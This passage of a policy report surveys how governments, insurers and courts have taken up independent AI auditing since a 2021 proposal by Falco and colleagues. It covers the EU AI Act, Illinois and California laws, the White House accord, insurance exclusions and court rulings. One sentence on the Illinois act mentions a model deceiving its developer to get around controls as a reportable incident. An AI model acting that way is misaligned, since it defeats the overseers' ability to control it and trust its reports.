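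Industry boards would still have a role alongside company-wide audits, because an auditor at the developer's offices knows little about how a particular hospital uses the model, what records it connects to the model or who checks the answers. Falco and colleagues proposed a "chain of custody" for a repaired car, which suggests that one auditor could answer for the model and another for what the hospital has added. The hospital's pass would then depend on the developer's. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, so an update to the model could require every hospital using it to seek a new review.

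## What governments, insurers and courts have done since 2021

Governments have done more than insurers or courts to introduce outside checks on AI, but the strongest requirements had not taken effect by December 2026. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from January 2028. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies, which gives companies no direct reason to seek an audit.

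### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and uses the method that the EU already applied to toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Whether a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a member state) must do the checking depends mainly on what the system is for.

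| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Part of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product, which checks the AI requirements too |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies EU-recognised technical standards; otherwise usually a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring | The provider |
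| Cars and aircraft | The existing approval authorities; the Act's requirements apply only as lawmakers add them to vehicle and aviation rules |

Most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk therefore need only a first-party audit. The Act largely does not apply directly to self-driving cars and aircraft, the 2021 article's main examples. Where the Act requires a notified body, the provider may choose which one and pays its fee. But member states designate and monitor these bodies, so the EU already has a form of the accreditation that Falco and colleagues left for later.

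Like its draft, the final Act roughly matches the AAA principles. Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues throughout a system's life, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Conformity assessment resembles the 2021 proposal's adherence principle, though that principle also covers local and industry rules. The largest difference from the proposal's audit trail is that the Act creates no public repository of near misses, although providers must keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to national authorities.

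None of this shows that the article influenced the Act, which does not cite it. Falco and colleagues cite the Commission's earlier draft.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal by Falco and colleagues also lacked detailed standards, since it called for a "building code" but did not write one.

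### The US Commerce Department's inquiry

In April 2023 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It asked what safety tests companies should run, what data auditors need, how regulators could encourage credible audits, and whether industries such as health care and employment need different approaches. It received more than 1,400 comments.

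The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 recommended that federal agencies help write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and that the government require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems where necessary. It also discussed financial auditing as a possible model and how liability law could hold companies to account.

All of these points overlap with the 2021 article, but an inquiry this large could have drawn them from many other sources. The NTIA also had no power to put its recommendations into effect. In September 2026 the United States still relied on self-regulation for the major developers, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

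### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028 each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's safety and disclosure rules. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

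The act is more specific about access and publication than the 2021 proposal. Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company can restrict note-taking and make them read documents on its premises. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The content of the audit is further from the 2021 model. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and much of the audit concerns whether the developer has followed it, as in the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe. The act lists topics that a framework must cover but leaves the developer to set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor also reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, rather than giving a binary verdict.

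The act also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A driverless car that killed one pedestrian would fall outside that definition. Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models, whereas Falco and colleagues wanted to let local committees add their own conditions.

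A small part of the act resembles the article's shared incident records. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2029 the state's emergency management agency will send lawmakers an anonymised summary each year. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm. The main exception, which is close to a near miss in aviation, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

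Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty against a developer that skips its audit, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit, their second level of assurance, at $1 million or more. A first offender could therefore pay no more in penalties than it would have paid for a reasonably thorough audit. The fine alone is a weak deterrent for companies of this size, though repeat penalties and bad publicity would add to the pressure.

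The act's origins are another reason not to credit the 2021 article. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a California report on frontier AI policy. California adopted it in a 2025 law, SB 53, under which developers design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies can verify what they say. That law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Illinois added the compulsory audit.

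### California regulates the auditors

California took up the part of the proposal about who may audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither requires any company to be audited.

Under the first, SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, provided that payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor documentation. An earlier version would have created a dedicated AI safety commission, according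 to the California State Assembly's *SB 813* analysis, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, auditors must register before they sell or carry out any audit the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. This is close to the professional licensing that Falco and colleagues thought might come later.

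Lawmakers weakened one safeguard before enacting the bill. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version forbids auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It adds a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but this may be hard to enforce against an auditor who hopes to be hired the following year.

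Virginia may follow by introducing licences. Its legislature has told a commission to study the subject and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such measures and contributed to the bills in Illinois and California.

Neither the Illinois act nor SB 813 mentions the 2021 article. Statutes rarely cite scholarship, so their silence says little about influence either way.

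### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. The draft has no legal force.

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that includes independent audits. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board faintly resembles the national oversight boards in the 2021 proposal, though Falco and colleagues wanted one for each industry that uses automated systems.

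The accord first had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The commitment remains voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so they may hire auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

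The accord also does not define who may carry out an audit or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the argument still holds, since a developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls without clearly breaking the accord.

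Better definitions would solve only part of the problem, because a binary rule also depends on a reliable test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously hard to build, and that experts agree little on the key risks.

### Insurers

Falco and colleagues expected insurers to refuse cover to companies without risk assessments and continuous logs. Some insurers have instead excluded AI altogether. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it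 had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

A blanket exclusion works against the article's reasoning. A company with careful assessments and complete logs loses its cover just as a careless one does, so insurers give neither a reason to improve. The insurers' motive is understandable, since they can absorb a large loss at one client more easily than thousands of simultaneous claims from clients who rely on the same faulty model. Auditing each client would not remove that shared risk, which is another reason to examine the model's developer as well.

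Exclusions may still encourage audits indirectly, by sending companies to specialist insurers that inspect a system before covering it. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, three years before the article, and examines the model first. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and it assesses each tool before insuring it.

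These checks are closer to second-party audits than to the independent audits proposed in 2021, because the insurer or its agent examines a customer for its own purposes. That may be an advantage, since an insurer that passes a dangerous system has to pay the claims, whereas an auditor paid by the developer may lose a client by failing one. But an insurer only needs to know whether the premium covers the likely losses, and it has no obvious reason to publish its findings.

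The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closer to the article's model. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and links insurance to certification against it. Desai reports that AIUC has joined with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, to combine this certification with an established examination of companies' security controls. The certification includes new tests of the agents every quarter. The arrangement brings together an insurance business, accountants and a common standard much as Falco and colleagues imagined, but participation is voluntary. It also covers business software rather than the cars and robots in the article.

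### Courts

The article predicted that courts would enforce audits through negligence law, which requires reasonable care. Courts can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution even if its industry has not adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A court could in principle apply the same reasoning to an AI company that skipped an affordable and effective audit, but it would first need evidence that the audit would probably have prevented the harm.

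In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had given the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. Records of testing might have helped Air Canada's defence, but the ruling did not depend on an audit, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

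In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The claims concerned defective design and inadequate warnings. According to the *Washington Post*, Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's computer. The dispute supports the article's case for crash recorders. It also suggests that someone other than the manufacturer should hold a copy of such data, which the article's general description of the audit trail does not require.

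Under SB 813, now law in California, an audit that followed a standard identified under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company can use a good audit to argue that it took care, and the injured person can argue that the audit missed something. The law does not specify what a court should infer if there was no audit, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

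That is probably the right weight for a judge to give an audit when quality varies so much. If passing an audit protected a company from lawsuits, lenient auditors would be more valuable to their clients. Illinois's act may give courts more evidence. It creates no new right for injured people to sue but leaves existing rights unchanged, and from 2028 their lawyers will be able to read the published audit reports.
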